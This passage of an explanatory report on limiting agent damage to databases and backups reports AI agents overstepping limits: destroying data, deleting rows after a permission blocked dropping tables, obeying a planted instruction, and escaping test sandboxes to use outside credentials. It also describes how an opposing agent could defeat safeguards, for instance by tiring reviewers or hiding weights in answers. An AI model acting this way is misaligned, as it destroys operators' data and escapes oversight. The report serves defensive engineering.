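| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
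| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| SQLite | 67 | No accounts | 27 | No accounts |

With standard accounts, the share of trials that ended in permanent loss ranged from zero on Cassandra, because of its automatic snapshots, to about 15 per cent on MySQL and SQLite.

Restricted accounts eliminated the loss of original rows on Valkey and Kafka. On Valkey, nearly all the losses had come from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted account could not run. On Kafka, 12 of the 14 losses had come from deleting records or whole streams of messages, which the restricted account also could not do.

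On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, restricted accounts barely changed the loss of original rows. Between a third and just over half of these losses came from agents obeying the planted note about cancelled orders. The restricted account permitted those deletions because an application may legitimately need them. Agents also found substitutes for forbidden commands. In 8 of 36 trials of the disk-space task on MySQL, the restricted account blocked an agent from emptying or dropping a table, and the agent then deleted rows from that table in its next command or soon after. The same happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL.

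Least privilege therefore helps when the task never needs the harmful command. It can't block a bad deletion without also blocking good ones that use the same command, so accounts that must delete rows also need a cap on how many they can delete. The restrictions reduced success on ordinary tasks by at most nine percentage points, although on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey the models were too unreliable for the researchers to detect a drop.

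On Valkey, agents still destroyed data even though each of the four main models passed fewer than half of the simple control tasks, because emptying a database takes one word and no knowledge of what it contains. A larger model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, was more competent but lost data about as often as the small ones. The researchers ran that comparison only once per task, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size. They didn't test the strongest commercial models.

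Several choices in the test setup affected the results. Valkey's losses would have been lower if new connections had not started in the live database. MySQL normally keeps a log that could help rebuild lost data, but the researchers loaded the data with logging off and cleared the log before each trial. ClickHouse lets users restore a table within eight minutes of dropping it, and the researchers tried within seconds, which a real operator may not manage.

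The 432 trials per program also provide less evidence than 432 independent trials would, because they come from only 12 kinds of task. When the researchers compared results by kind of task, no single program showed a statistically significant reduction in lost original rows, a measure they added after seeing the first results. The explanation is more convincing than the exact percentages, since the losses disappeared where the restricted account blocked the commands that had caused them and persisted where it didn't. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. With standard accounts, the share of trials with a permanent loss ranged from 3 per cent for one model to 17 per cent for another.

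### Many small actions

A limit on each action doesn't limit what a series of actions can do. Suppose an agent can delete at most 500 rows per command, with no limit on the number of commands. It can empty a table of two million rows with 4,000 commands, which takes less than seven minutes at ten commands a second.

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because a faulty software installation left old code in the program that sent its orders to the stock market. While handling 212 small customer orders, the program sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. According to the US securities regulator, the SEC, these led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others.

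The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would probably have stopped very little. The SEC also found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

US rules already required brokers to limit their total exposure. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that a broker's controls must address orders that exceed preset total limits on credit and capital. An agent's operator can set a similar budget for deletions, payments or messages:

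rows deleted by all agents in any 24 hours ≤ *B*

If the daily budget *B* is 10,000 rows and someone notices a problem within seven days, the agents can delete at most 70,000 rows before then. A cap of 500 rows a minute alone would allow 720,000 in a single day. The two limits work well together because the rate cap limits the damage from a sudden mistake, while the budget limits the damage from one that continues for hours.

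Agents that work on the same data should share one deletion budget rather than each having their own. If a company runs 40 agents and lets each delete 10,000 rows a day, together they can delete 400,000 rows a day from the same table. The budget should also cover any 24-hour period instead of restarting at midnight. Otherwise, an agent could use one day's budget at 23:55 and the next day's at 00:05.

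Agents that act at the same moment can exceed a shared limit. Suppose they have deleted 9,400 rows out of a limit of 10,000 when two of them each ask to delete 500 more. Each request fits within the limit, but together they exceed it by 400. The database can prevent this by updating the count and deleting the rows in one transaction, so that it checks the second request against the new total.

An agent can also use up the whole budget on pointless deletions and block everyone else's work. Operators can reserve part of the budget for staff, who may need it to repair the problem.

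### Agents acting together

Budgets don't catch small actions that are harmful only in combination. An outage of DynamoDB, AWS's database service, began this way on 19 October 2025. Customers' programs find DynamoDB through an internet address record, which AWS updates automatically. One program writes plans for the record, and three copies of a second program apply them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of those copies interfered with each other:

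1. One copy began applying a plan after checking that it was newer than the current one. It then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and started its routine deletion of old plans.
3. The slow copy finally applied its plan, which by now was out of date, over the newer one.
4. The second copy deleted that plan because it was so old. The plan was in use, so every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared.

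Customers in the region couldn't make new connections to DynamoDB for nearly three hours. Deleting one old plan is routine, so no reasonable cap would have blocked it. A rule about the result could have blocked it, such as one that blocks any change that would leave a live service with no addresses. The minimum capacity in the S3 tool is a rule of this kind. AWS disabled the automation worldwide and said it would add protection against incorrect plans before switching it back on.

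Load balancers distribute traffic among servers, and later in the same outage, faulty health checks took working ones out of service. AWS is now limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove when this happens. An operator would also need to limit the total they can remove if many load balancers fail their checks together.

Copies of the same agent are likely to make the same mistakes. When Kaya and colleagues ran each task three times with the same model, either all three runs permanently lost data or none did in 94 to 96 per cent of cases. Because most runs lost no data, the outcomes would often have matched by chance, but random losses at the same overall rate would have produced a match in only about 82 per cent of cases.

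Suppose a company gives 100 copies of an agent the same instruction, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misreading it. If their errors are independent, on average one agent will misread it. If they all reason alike, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 will. The average is the same, but all 100 are far more likely to fail together in the second case. Operators can reduce this risk by giving a new instruction to one agent first and checking its work before the others start.

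### Slow damage

Google distinguishes sudden losses from creeping ones, such as those caused by a program that deletes ten rows a minute for weeks. A cap of 500 rows a minute wouldn't stop this program, which would delete 14,400 rows a day. If a company keeps deleted rows for 30 days and notices the problem after 40, it can't recover the 144,000 rows deleted in the first ten days.

A daily budget of 10,000 rows would stop that program within 17 hours. But an agent that wrongly deletes 5,000 rows a day would stay within the budget, and if an agent slowly changed rows instead of deleting them, those changes might not count towards it. Finding such damage requires a separate check of the data.

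Google runs programs called validators, which look for data that contradicts other data. In Google Drive, for example, they check that the files listed in a folder match the contents stored. In 2013, they found and automatically repaired mismatches that could otherwise have become an emergency. Gmail's engineers expect their validators to reveal within 24 hours a bug that makes data inconsistent, and each validator has found real problems.

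Engineers stop using validators that raise an alarm over every harmless change, so Google recommends checking only for errors that would be devastating to users. Validators also use a lot of computing resources. Gmail's largest check is too big to run daily, so Google splits it into 10 to 14 parts and runs one part a day. Damage could go undetected for up to two weeks, which is fine if deleted data stays recoverable for 30 days but far too slow if it stays recoverable for only 48 hours.

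A car rental company could check every night that each paid invoice has a matching booking. This would reveal a missing booking, but not a price that an agent had lowered in both records. To catch errors like that, the company can compare old records with a locked backup. Last year's invoices, for instance, should be identical in the live database and the backup. Google uses the term "trust points" for data that it has verified and that no longer changes.

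Comparing a random sample is often enough. If an agent has altered a fraction *f* of the old invoices, the chance that a sample of *k* invoices misses all the altered ones is about

(1 − *f*)^*k*

Suppose the agent has altered one invoice in 1,000, and the company compares 1,000 random invoices every night. The chance of missing the damage is about 37 per cent after one night and less than 0.1 per cent after seven. If the agent has altered only one invoice in a million, the samples will probably miss it for a long time, so the company would have to compare every invoice.

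The agent shouldn't be able to edit the validator, its schedule or its alerts. The agent's own report can't replace the check either. When Kaya and colleagues compared their agents' reports with the actual damage, at least a fifth of the damaging trials had no report an operator could have relied on. Usually the agent had reached its 15-turn limit without writing a report.

Finding slow damage early also makes it easier to repair. Google warns that bad data spreads as it is copied into other records, and that each damaged record may need to be restored to a different point in time. If an agent damaged one booking on 3 March and another on 20 March, staff need a log of which rows it changed and when, so they can restore only those two bookings.

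## Which safeguards hold against an agent that works against them

If an agent alters old invoices by mistake, a nightly comparison with a locked backup will catch the change. An agent trying to conceal the change might first look for a way to stop the comparison. Opposition means acting to defeat a safeguard, whatever the cause. The agent may be following an attacker's instructions from a web page, pursuing a harmful goal that the model acquired in training, or just trying to finish a task that the safeguard gets in the way of.

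### The argument

The case for treating opposition separately has three steps:

1. A safeguard limits the worst case only if the agent cannot obtain the authority to remove it.
2. A capable agent may obtain any authority it can reach from where it runs.
3. Therefore, only safeguards whose authority lies beyond that reach protect against opposition as well as mistakes.

Authority means anything that is enough to remove or weaken the safeguard, such as an administrator's password, physical access to a disk, or a person who would do it if asked.

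An agent can gain access to much more than the credentials it was given allow. Suppose an agent has a login for the server on which a company builds its software. A settings file on that server contains a key to the company's password store. The store holds an administrator's login for the cloud account, and that administrator can delete the backups. The agent could delete the backups by using the key and then the administrator's login, even though nobody gave it permission to.

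To map an agent's reach, an operator can list the credentials the agent holds, add every credential that those give access to, and repeat until the list stops growing. Write *R* for the final list and *K*(*s*) for the credentials that can each remove safeguard *s*. The safeguard passes if the two lists have nothing in common:

*K*(*s*) ∩ *R* = ∅

Saul (2026), who manages AWS's incident response team for customers, recommends taking a similar inventory of each AI system before anything goes wrong. The inventory covers the system's roles, keys and service accounts, and the chains of trust between services.

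A less thorough inventory is often enough to guard against mistakes, because an agent is unlikely to follow a whole chain of credentials by accident. But PocketOS's agent needed to follow only one link, which it did by searching for a token and finding it in an unrelated file.

### Safeguards that take time to remove

The first premise is slightly too strong. An agent that took control of a blockchain time lock, for example, would still have to wait out the current delay before it could shorten it. A safeguard that the agent can remove therefore still limits the damage if

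time to remove it > time to notice + time to stop the agent

Most settings fail this condition. Anyone with the right permission can change a retention period from 30 days to zero in seconds.

The premise also gives only a necessary condition, because an agent can sometimes defeat a safeguard without removing it, for example by waiting for a locked backup to expire.

### How much a capable agent can reach

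The second premise is only that an agent *may* obtain what it can reach, which is all that worst-case planning requires. Recent events make it plausible. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reported in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic's newer models still occasionally used credentials or files from outside a test sandbox.

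Three US agencies now advise AI developers to plan for this. They are the standards agency NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends designing security controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI.)

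Many agents would fail to find a chain of three credentials, but an operator who relies on that has to reconsider it with each new model. The operator has to move the backup credential out of the agent's reach only once, as long as nobody copies it back.

**Flaws in the enforcing software.** A backup store may look unreachable on a chart of permissions but have a bug in its login page that lets anyone in. The argument still holds in that case, because the bug puts the authority within reach. But because such bugs are possible, operators can never be sure their list *R* is complete.

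Attackers still get in more often through stolen or misused credentials than through software vulnerabilities. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,158 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Seventy-nine per cent of the attacks began with an attempt to obtain or use someone's credentials, while 18 per cent began with a software vulnerability, down from 32 per cent a year earlier. Sophos warns that the share beginning with a vulnerability could rise again because AI has become so good at finding them. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) summarises a recent Google report of an attack in which an AI agent read security patches, worked out how to exploit the flaws they fixed, and breached a server without human direction.

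The practical response is to have at least one safeguard that depends on very little software, such as a backup disk stored unplugged in a cupboard, which an agent can't log in to. If a copy has to stay online, keeping it with a different provider makes it less likely that one bug will expose both the copy and the original.

Out-of-band approval leaves the decision to a person, but an agent may be able to deceive that person with a convincing message. Half of the attacks in Sophos's survey began with phishing or a malicious email. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, doesn't fully solve the problem either. Among the victims whose attackers got in with compromised credentials, 97 per cent used it on at least some of their systems.

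A company can make deception harder by requiring the backup provider to call back on a number agreed in advance and to obtain approval from two people. A lock that nobody can lift gives stronger protection, because even a deceived administrator can't remove it, but it also means nobody can correct a mistake in the lock's settings.

Some engineers would object that safeguards against a hostile agent are premature because mistakes are the main danger. The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club weren't trying to defeat anything, and ordinary backups out of their reach would have been enough. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert on attackers who use AI agents, gives this view some support. CISA says these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target, so it recommends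 familiar measures such as prompt security updates and least privilege.

The objection is right that an operator who expects an agent to work against its safeguards still needs backups, narrow permissions and undo periods. That expectation changes who should have authority over them. For backups, separating that authority can be cheap, since a second cloud account with its own administrator costs little more than a second folder in the first account.

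Speed also matters more than the objection implies. If an attacker needs six hours to find and delete the backups, an engineer alerted after one hour may be able to stop the attack. If an agent uses the same technique but needs only ten minutes, the same alert comes too late.

The distinction between mistakes and opposition is also not always clear. In Kaya and colleagues' database study, some agents that were blocked from dropping a table deleted its rows instead. They were trying to free up disk space, as instructed, but they still got around the restriction.

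### Ransomware attacks on backups

Ransomware attacks provide the best evidence of how well backups survive deliberate attempts to destroy them. The attackers often have administrator rights by the time they encrypt the data, and they have a strong motive to destroy the backups because a victim who can restore the data has less reason to pay.

Bocada's *In A Ransomware Attack, Your Backups Are The Target*, a software vendor's blog post, cites Vanson Bourne research on 2,974 ransomware victims. Attackers tried to compromise the backups in 94 per cent of the attacks and succeeded in 57 per cent of those attempts, or about 54 per cent of all attacks. Bocada also cites a survey of 1,200 victims in which 96 per cent of attacks targeted backups. Object First's *ESG Research Finds Immutable Backup Storage Following Zero Trust*, a press release from a company that sells backup storage, reports the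 same figure from its own survey.

Halcyon's *Data Backups Targeted in 94% of Ransomware Attacks* (2024) reports that 67 per cent of ransomware victims with compromised backups paid the ransom, compared with 36 per cent of those whose backups were safe. The median payments were $2 million and $1.062 million respectively. The compromised backups may not explain all of the difference, because a company that protects its backups badly probably protects other systems badly too.

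More recent surveys disagree about how well victims recover:

| Survey | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos, 2026 | Sophos, which sells security products | 66% of victims with encrypted data used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier |
| Omdia, 2026 | Object First | 39% of victims recovered at least three-quarters of their data, down from 57% |
| OpenText | OpenText, which sells data management and security software | 15% of victims fully recovered their data |

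The Omdia figures come from Lagonsin's *Ransomware attacks rise as backup recovery worsens* (2026), and the OpenText figure comes from BetaNews' *Confidence in ransomware recovery is high but actual success rates remain low*.

The surveys used different questions. A company that restored a single server from a backup and lost everything else could count towards Sophos's 66 per cent but not towards the other two figures. Sophos also let victims choose more than one answer, and 48 per cent said they had paid and got data back, so some must have both paid and used backups. Only 2 per cent recovered nothing. Omdia also surveyed larger companies. These differences don't easily explain why one survey shows an improvement and another a sharp decline over a similar period. The gloomier trend should be treated with caution because Object First benefits if buyers think ordinary backups fail.

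Omdia also asked about "absolute immutability", meaning that nobody can modify or delete a backup, not even top administrators or attackers with the company's credentials. Ninety-three per cent of the technology leaders called this critical, but only 16 per cent said they had it. StorageReview's *Omdia study highlights declining ransomware recovery rates and the immutability gap* explains that many products sold as immutable lack real separation from the company's administrators, so an attacker with the right account can still delete the snapshots or stored files.

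When attackers hit South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service in June 2024, they deleted the backups and encrypted the working systems, according to an expert quoted by ITWeb. This made it much harder to restore services during a public health crisis.

Surveys are poor evidence for which design works best, because companies with better backups usually have better staff and defences too. There are few agent incidents, but they show more specifically what survived. In the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases, the customer's credentials didn't give access to the surviving copy. The law professor's notes survived in Dropbox, which is weaker protection because an agent with access to the owner's account could have deleted them there too.

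Ransomware is an imperfect guide to agents. Unlike a ransomware gang, which usually has to break in, an agent starts inside the company with valid credentials. A gang also has a reason to keep the data recoverable with its own key, because it wants to be paid. An agent that destroys data has no such reason, and the company couldn't get the data back by paying.

### Who can remove each safeguard

An operator can test any safeguard by asking who can shorten it, switch it off, exhaust it or wait it out.

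An agent usually needs special authority to switch off a safeguard or shorten how long it lasts, such as permission to change a retention period, but it may need none to exhaust the safeguard. If a backup store keeps a fixed number of copies, an agent with only the permission to make backups can create enough new ones to replace all the older copies. An agent could also exhaust a human reviewer's attention by sending 60 harmless requests for approval before the harmful one, by which point the reviewer is more likely to approve without reading.

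An agent also needs no authority to wait for backups to expire. If it quietly corrupts old records and nobody notices for longer than the company keeps its backups, every remaining backup contains the damage, even though every lock worked as intended.

The table lists the practices that operators use to limit or repair damage and shows whether each one holds. A practice "holds" if it still limits the damage when the agent is trying to defeat it.

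| Practice | What it relies on | Against a mistake | Against opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The model following them | Makes mistakes rarer | Fails |
| Approval of each action | An attentive person and an accurate description | Catches some mistakes | Weak, because the agent can mislead or tire the reviewer |
| Soft deletion that the agent can purge | The agent leaving the trash alone | Works until the agent empties the trash | Fails |
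| Soft deletion that only the provider can purge | Someone noticing before the window closes | Works well | Holds until the window closes |
| Delayed execution | A queue the agent can't skip and an alert it can't silence | Works if someone reads the alert | Holds if both are out of the agent's reach |
| Staging | A separate account for commits, and careful review | Works well | Holds until someone commits a harmful change by mistake |
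| Checkpoints on the same machine | An intact disk and saved states the agent can't delete | Allows quick repair | Fails if the agent gains administrator rights |
| Backup with a lock that administrators can lift | The safety of the administrators' logins | Works well | Fails if the agent obtains one of them |
| Backup in a separate account with a lock nobody can lift | The provider's software and the survival of the account | Works well | Holds until the lock expires |
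| Offline copy | Someone updating, disconnecting and testing it | Works, but loses more recent data | Holds while disconnected |
| Least privilege | Correct permissions and no stray credentials | Works if the task doesn't need the harmful command | Holds only if stronger credentials are out of reach |
| Caps and budgets | A counter the agent can't edit | Limits the amount lost | Limits the amount, but the agent can pick the most valuable data |
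| Restricted network access | A gateway outside the agent's machine | Prevents many leaks | Holds unless an approved address passes data on |
| Emergency stop | Someone noticing, and a control the agent can't block | Prevents further damage | Holds if the agent can't reach the control |

Soft deletion and locked backups each appear twice because whether they hold depends on who has authority over them. Moving that authority is often easier than adding another safeguard. For instance, if an agent can purge deleted files, an administrator can revoke that permission without changing the rest of the system.

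Several of the safeguards that hold do so only for a limited time, so someone still has to notice the damage before that time runs out. An agent working against them has a reason to avoid detection, so the NCSC's advice to send alerts through a channel outside the company's own systems matters as much as the lock.

A daily cap on deletions still lets an agent choose which rows to delete. Suppose an agent may delete 10,000 rows a day from a table of two million bookings. An agent that makes a random mistake will probably delete mostly old and unimportant rows, but one that is trying to do harm could choose the 10,000 bookings that start tomorrow. To guard against a harmful agent, the operator has to estimate the loss from the most valuable rows the agent could choose rather than from average ones.

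### Stolen model weights

Once a model's weights leave an AI developer's control, no backup can restore that control. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, stored as large files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

If an agent deletes a model's weights, the developer can restore them from a backup, but a backup doesn't help if the agent sends a copy to someone else. The developer can't revoke stolen weights the way it can revoke an access token. Whoever has the copy can run it without the developer's monitoring or usage limits, and the developer's emergency stop doesn't work on other people's computers.

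Ordinary companies face a similar problem when criminals steal data. In 16 per cent of the attacks in Sophos's survey, the attackers both encrypted and stole data, which is more than a quarter of the attacks that encrypted any data. A perfect backup would let a company recover from the encryption but not from the theft.

Some extortion gangs steal data without encrypting it. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) describes how the gang CL0P stole data from many organisations at once through flaws in file-transfer software. Coveware estimates that close to 25 per cent of victims paid in CL0P's first campaign, and close to 20 per cent in a campaign in March 2023. Many saw payment as a way to end the problem, although paying can't ensure that a thief has deleted every copy.

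Since nobody can undo the theft of weights, the developer has to prevent it or make it slow enough to interrupt. The agencies advise developers to give particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model without monitoring.

Model weights are large files, so limiting outgoing data slows their theft. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and a gateway limits all data leaving the servers that hold them to 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights out would take 100 days. If someone notices after seven days, at most 70 gigabytes have left, or 7 per cent of the files. Legitimate answers fit easily within the limit, since a million answers of four kilobytes each total four gigabytes.

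The limit has to count all outgoing data, including ordinary answers, because an agent could hide pieces of the weights in them. Compressing the files to half their size would cut the time to 50 days, so the operator should leave a generous margin. A busy service may send far more than 10 gigabytes of answers a day and would need a higher limit, which gives less protection. The calculation assumes that the agent can't take over the gateway or carry the files out another way, such as through an employee's laptop.

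### Restoring something that is already damaged

Restoring a backup can also restore the harm. Suppose an agent at an AI company adds harmful examples to the training data on 3 March, and the company discovers this on 20 April. A backup from 19 April will open normally and pass routine tests, but it will contain the harmful examples.

The same thing happens with ransomware. ESG's *The Ransomware Reality* (2025), a survey sponsored by the backup company Cohesity, asked organisations where recent attacks had started. Twenty-four per cent named an old backup copy that reinstalled the attacker's software, and 30 per cent named the backup system itself. Respondents could evidently give several answers, so the figures overlap. ITWeb's expert adds that attackers often leave hidden accounts and remote-access tools, which can survive a restore.

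The company therefore needs a known clean date, a time before which it can show that the agent had not changed anything. In the example, recovery could go like this:

1. The engineers check logs that the agent couldn't edit and find that its first access was on 1 March.
2. They choose the backup from the night of 28 February and restore it to an isolated system.
3. They replace every credential the agent could have read, so that it can't return with an old one.
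4. They go through the changes made since 28 February and bring back only those they have checked.
5. They retrain or discard every model trained on the altered data, and check any code or data those models produced.

Without step 4, the company would lose 51 days of everyone's work. Trustworthy logs make this step much quicker because the engineers can concentrate on changes from the agent's account and any other account it could have used, such as a colleague's.

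The clean date also determines how long the company must keep its backups. If it keeps them for only 30 days, the oldest one on 20 April dates from 21 March, so no clean copy exists.

In its incident checklist, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. A company that kept its logs on the server the agent took over can only say the latter, because the agent may have deleted the evidence.

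A company can prove that a file hasn't changed since a given day by recording its hash that day and storing it where the agent can't alter it. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and even a small change to the file produces a different one. A matching hash doesn't prove that the file was clean when the hash was recorded. If the agent altered the training data on 3 March, a hash recorded on 4 March would match the altered version.

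### The October 2026 US practices

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It may also apply to companies that use such agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by planting instructions in a document. That distinction helps investigators find the cause but makes little difference to recovery, because a company needs the same clean backup whether its agent deleted the data unprompted or on an attacker's orders.

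Many of the recommended technical controls limit what an agent can reach. The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access they need, to allow connections only to approved addresses where possible, and to route all traffic through a monitored gateway. They also recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that exist for one task. Deleting the machine when the task ends removes anything the agent left on it, but also removes the evidence unless the machine has already sent its logs elsewhere.

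Developers should also look for places where an agent could leave programs or messages that outlast its task, and should stop agents from communicating outside the intended channels. Otherwise, 20 agents with separate budgets could coordinate to do what none of them could do alone.

The agencies recommend giving agents clear instructions about the limits of their task, but they don't rely on instructions alone. They also recommend enforcing a written policy automatically and having both people and AI systems try to break the controls. AI systems should do this testing only where straying outside the test couldn't harm critical systems.

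Developers should build ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent when they detect an incident or a near miss. According to Johnson, the guidance calls for policies on when a company should take a model or test offline. It also asks senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks.

Shutting an agent down can leave its work half done. If it has cancelled a customer's car booking but not yet made the new one, stopping it leaves the customer without a car. The stop should still take effect immediately, because waiting for a convenient moment would give the agent more time to do damage. A person can then use the log of completed steps to finish the work or compensate for it.

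Developers should verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume, because restoring the data doesn't close the route the agent used to reach it. For example, if an agent found an administrator's password in a settings file, restoring the server from a backup also restores the file and the password. A restarted agent could find the password again within minutes.

The agencies list "clean recovery baselines" and drills of recovery plans among the established security measures that developers should already have. The controls specific to AI focus on keeping agents within bounds. That is a sensible priority for developers, since a backup can't undo a theft of weights or an attack on another company. But the practices are voluntary, so their effect depends on how many developers adopt them.

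### Models as insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reaches much the same conclusion in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He argues that companies should treat advanced models as they treat employees with access to important systems. Even an honest employee can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Companies already deal with this by giving each of these employees an identity, limiting their privileges and logging what they do.

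Nadella wants the controls on a model's access and actions to be outside the model. He cites a security principle from the 1970s that whatever enforces a program's permissions must be beyond that program's control. The first premise of the argument above is similar, but the argument also includes the possibility that the agent reaches the enforcement mechanisms indirectly, through another account or a person.

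*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella's seven principles include an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person pause or shut down a model mid-task. Another principle is that every meaningful action should leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read. Nadella also wants companies to be able to reconstruct how a result came about without relying on the model's own account, which they must do to establish a clean date after an incident.

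Neely gives the example of a brilliant analyst at a bank, who doesn't automatically get the right to sign for payments, because the ability to do a job and authority over money are separate questions. Neely thinks most companies decide both with a single click when they install an AI system.

The advice suits Microsoft, which sells software for managing identities and permissions, but it may still be right. Comparing agents to employees has weaknesses, though. Companies rely partly on employees' fear of dismissal or prosecution, and a model has no comparable reason to hold back. An agent can also work through the night and copy files faster than any employee could. Agents may therefore need limits on speed and amount that would be unnecessary for a person.

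Requiring two people to approve an action works because two employees are unlikely to make the same mistake or take a bribe from the same attacker. But two copies of one model may well respond to the same planted instruction in the same way. Nadella's principles address part of this problem by ruling out a model that checks its own work. Before a backup is deleted, a company could require approval from a person who has no part in the agent's task and receives the request directly from the backup provider.
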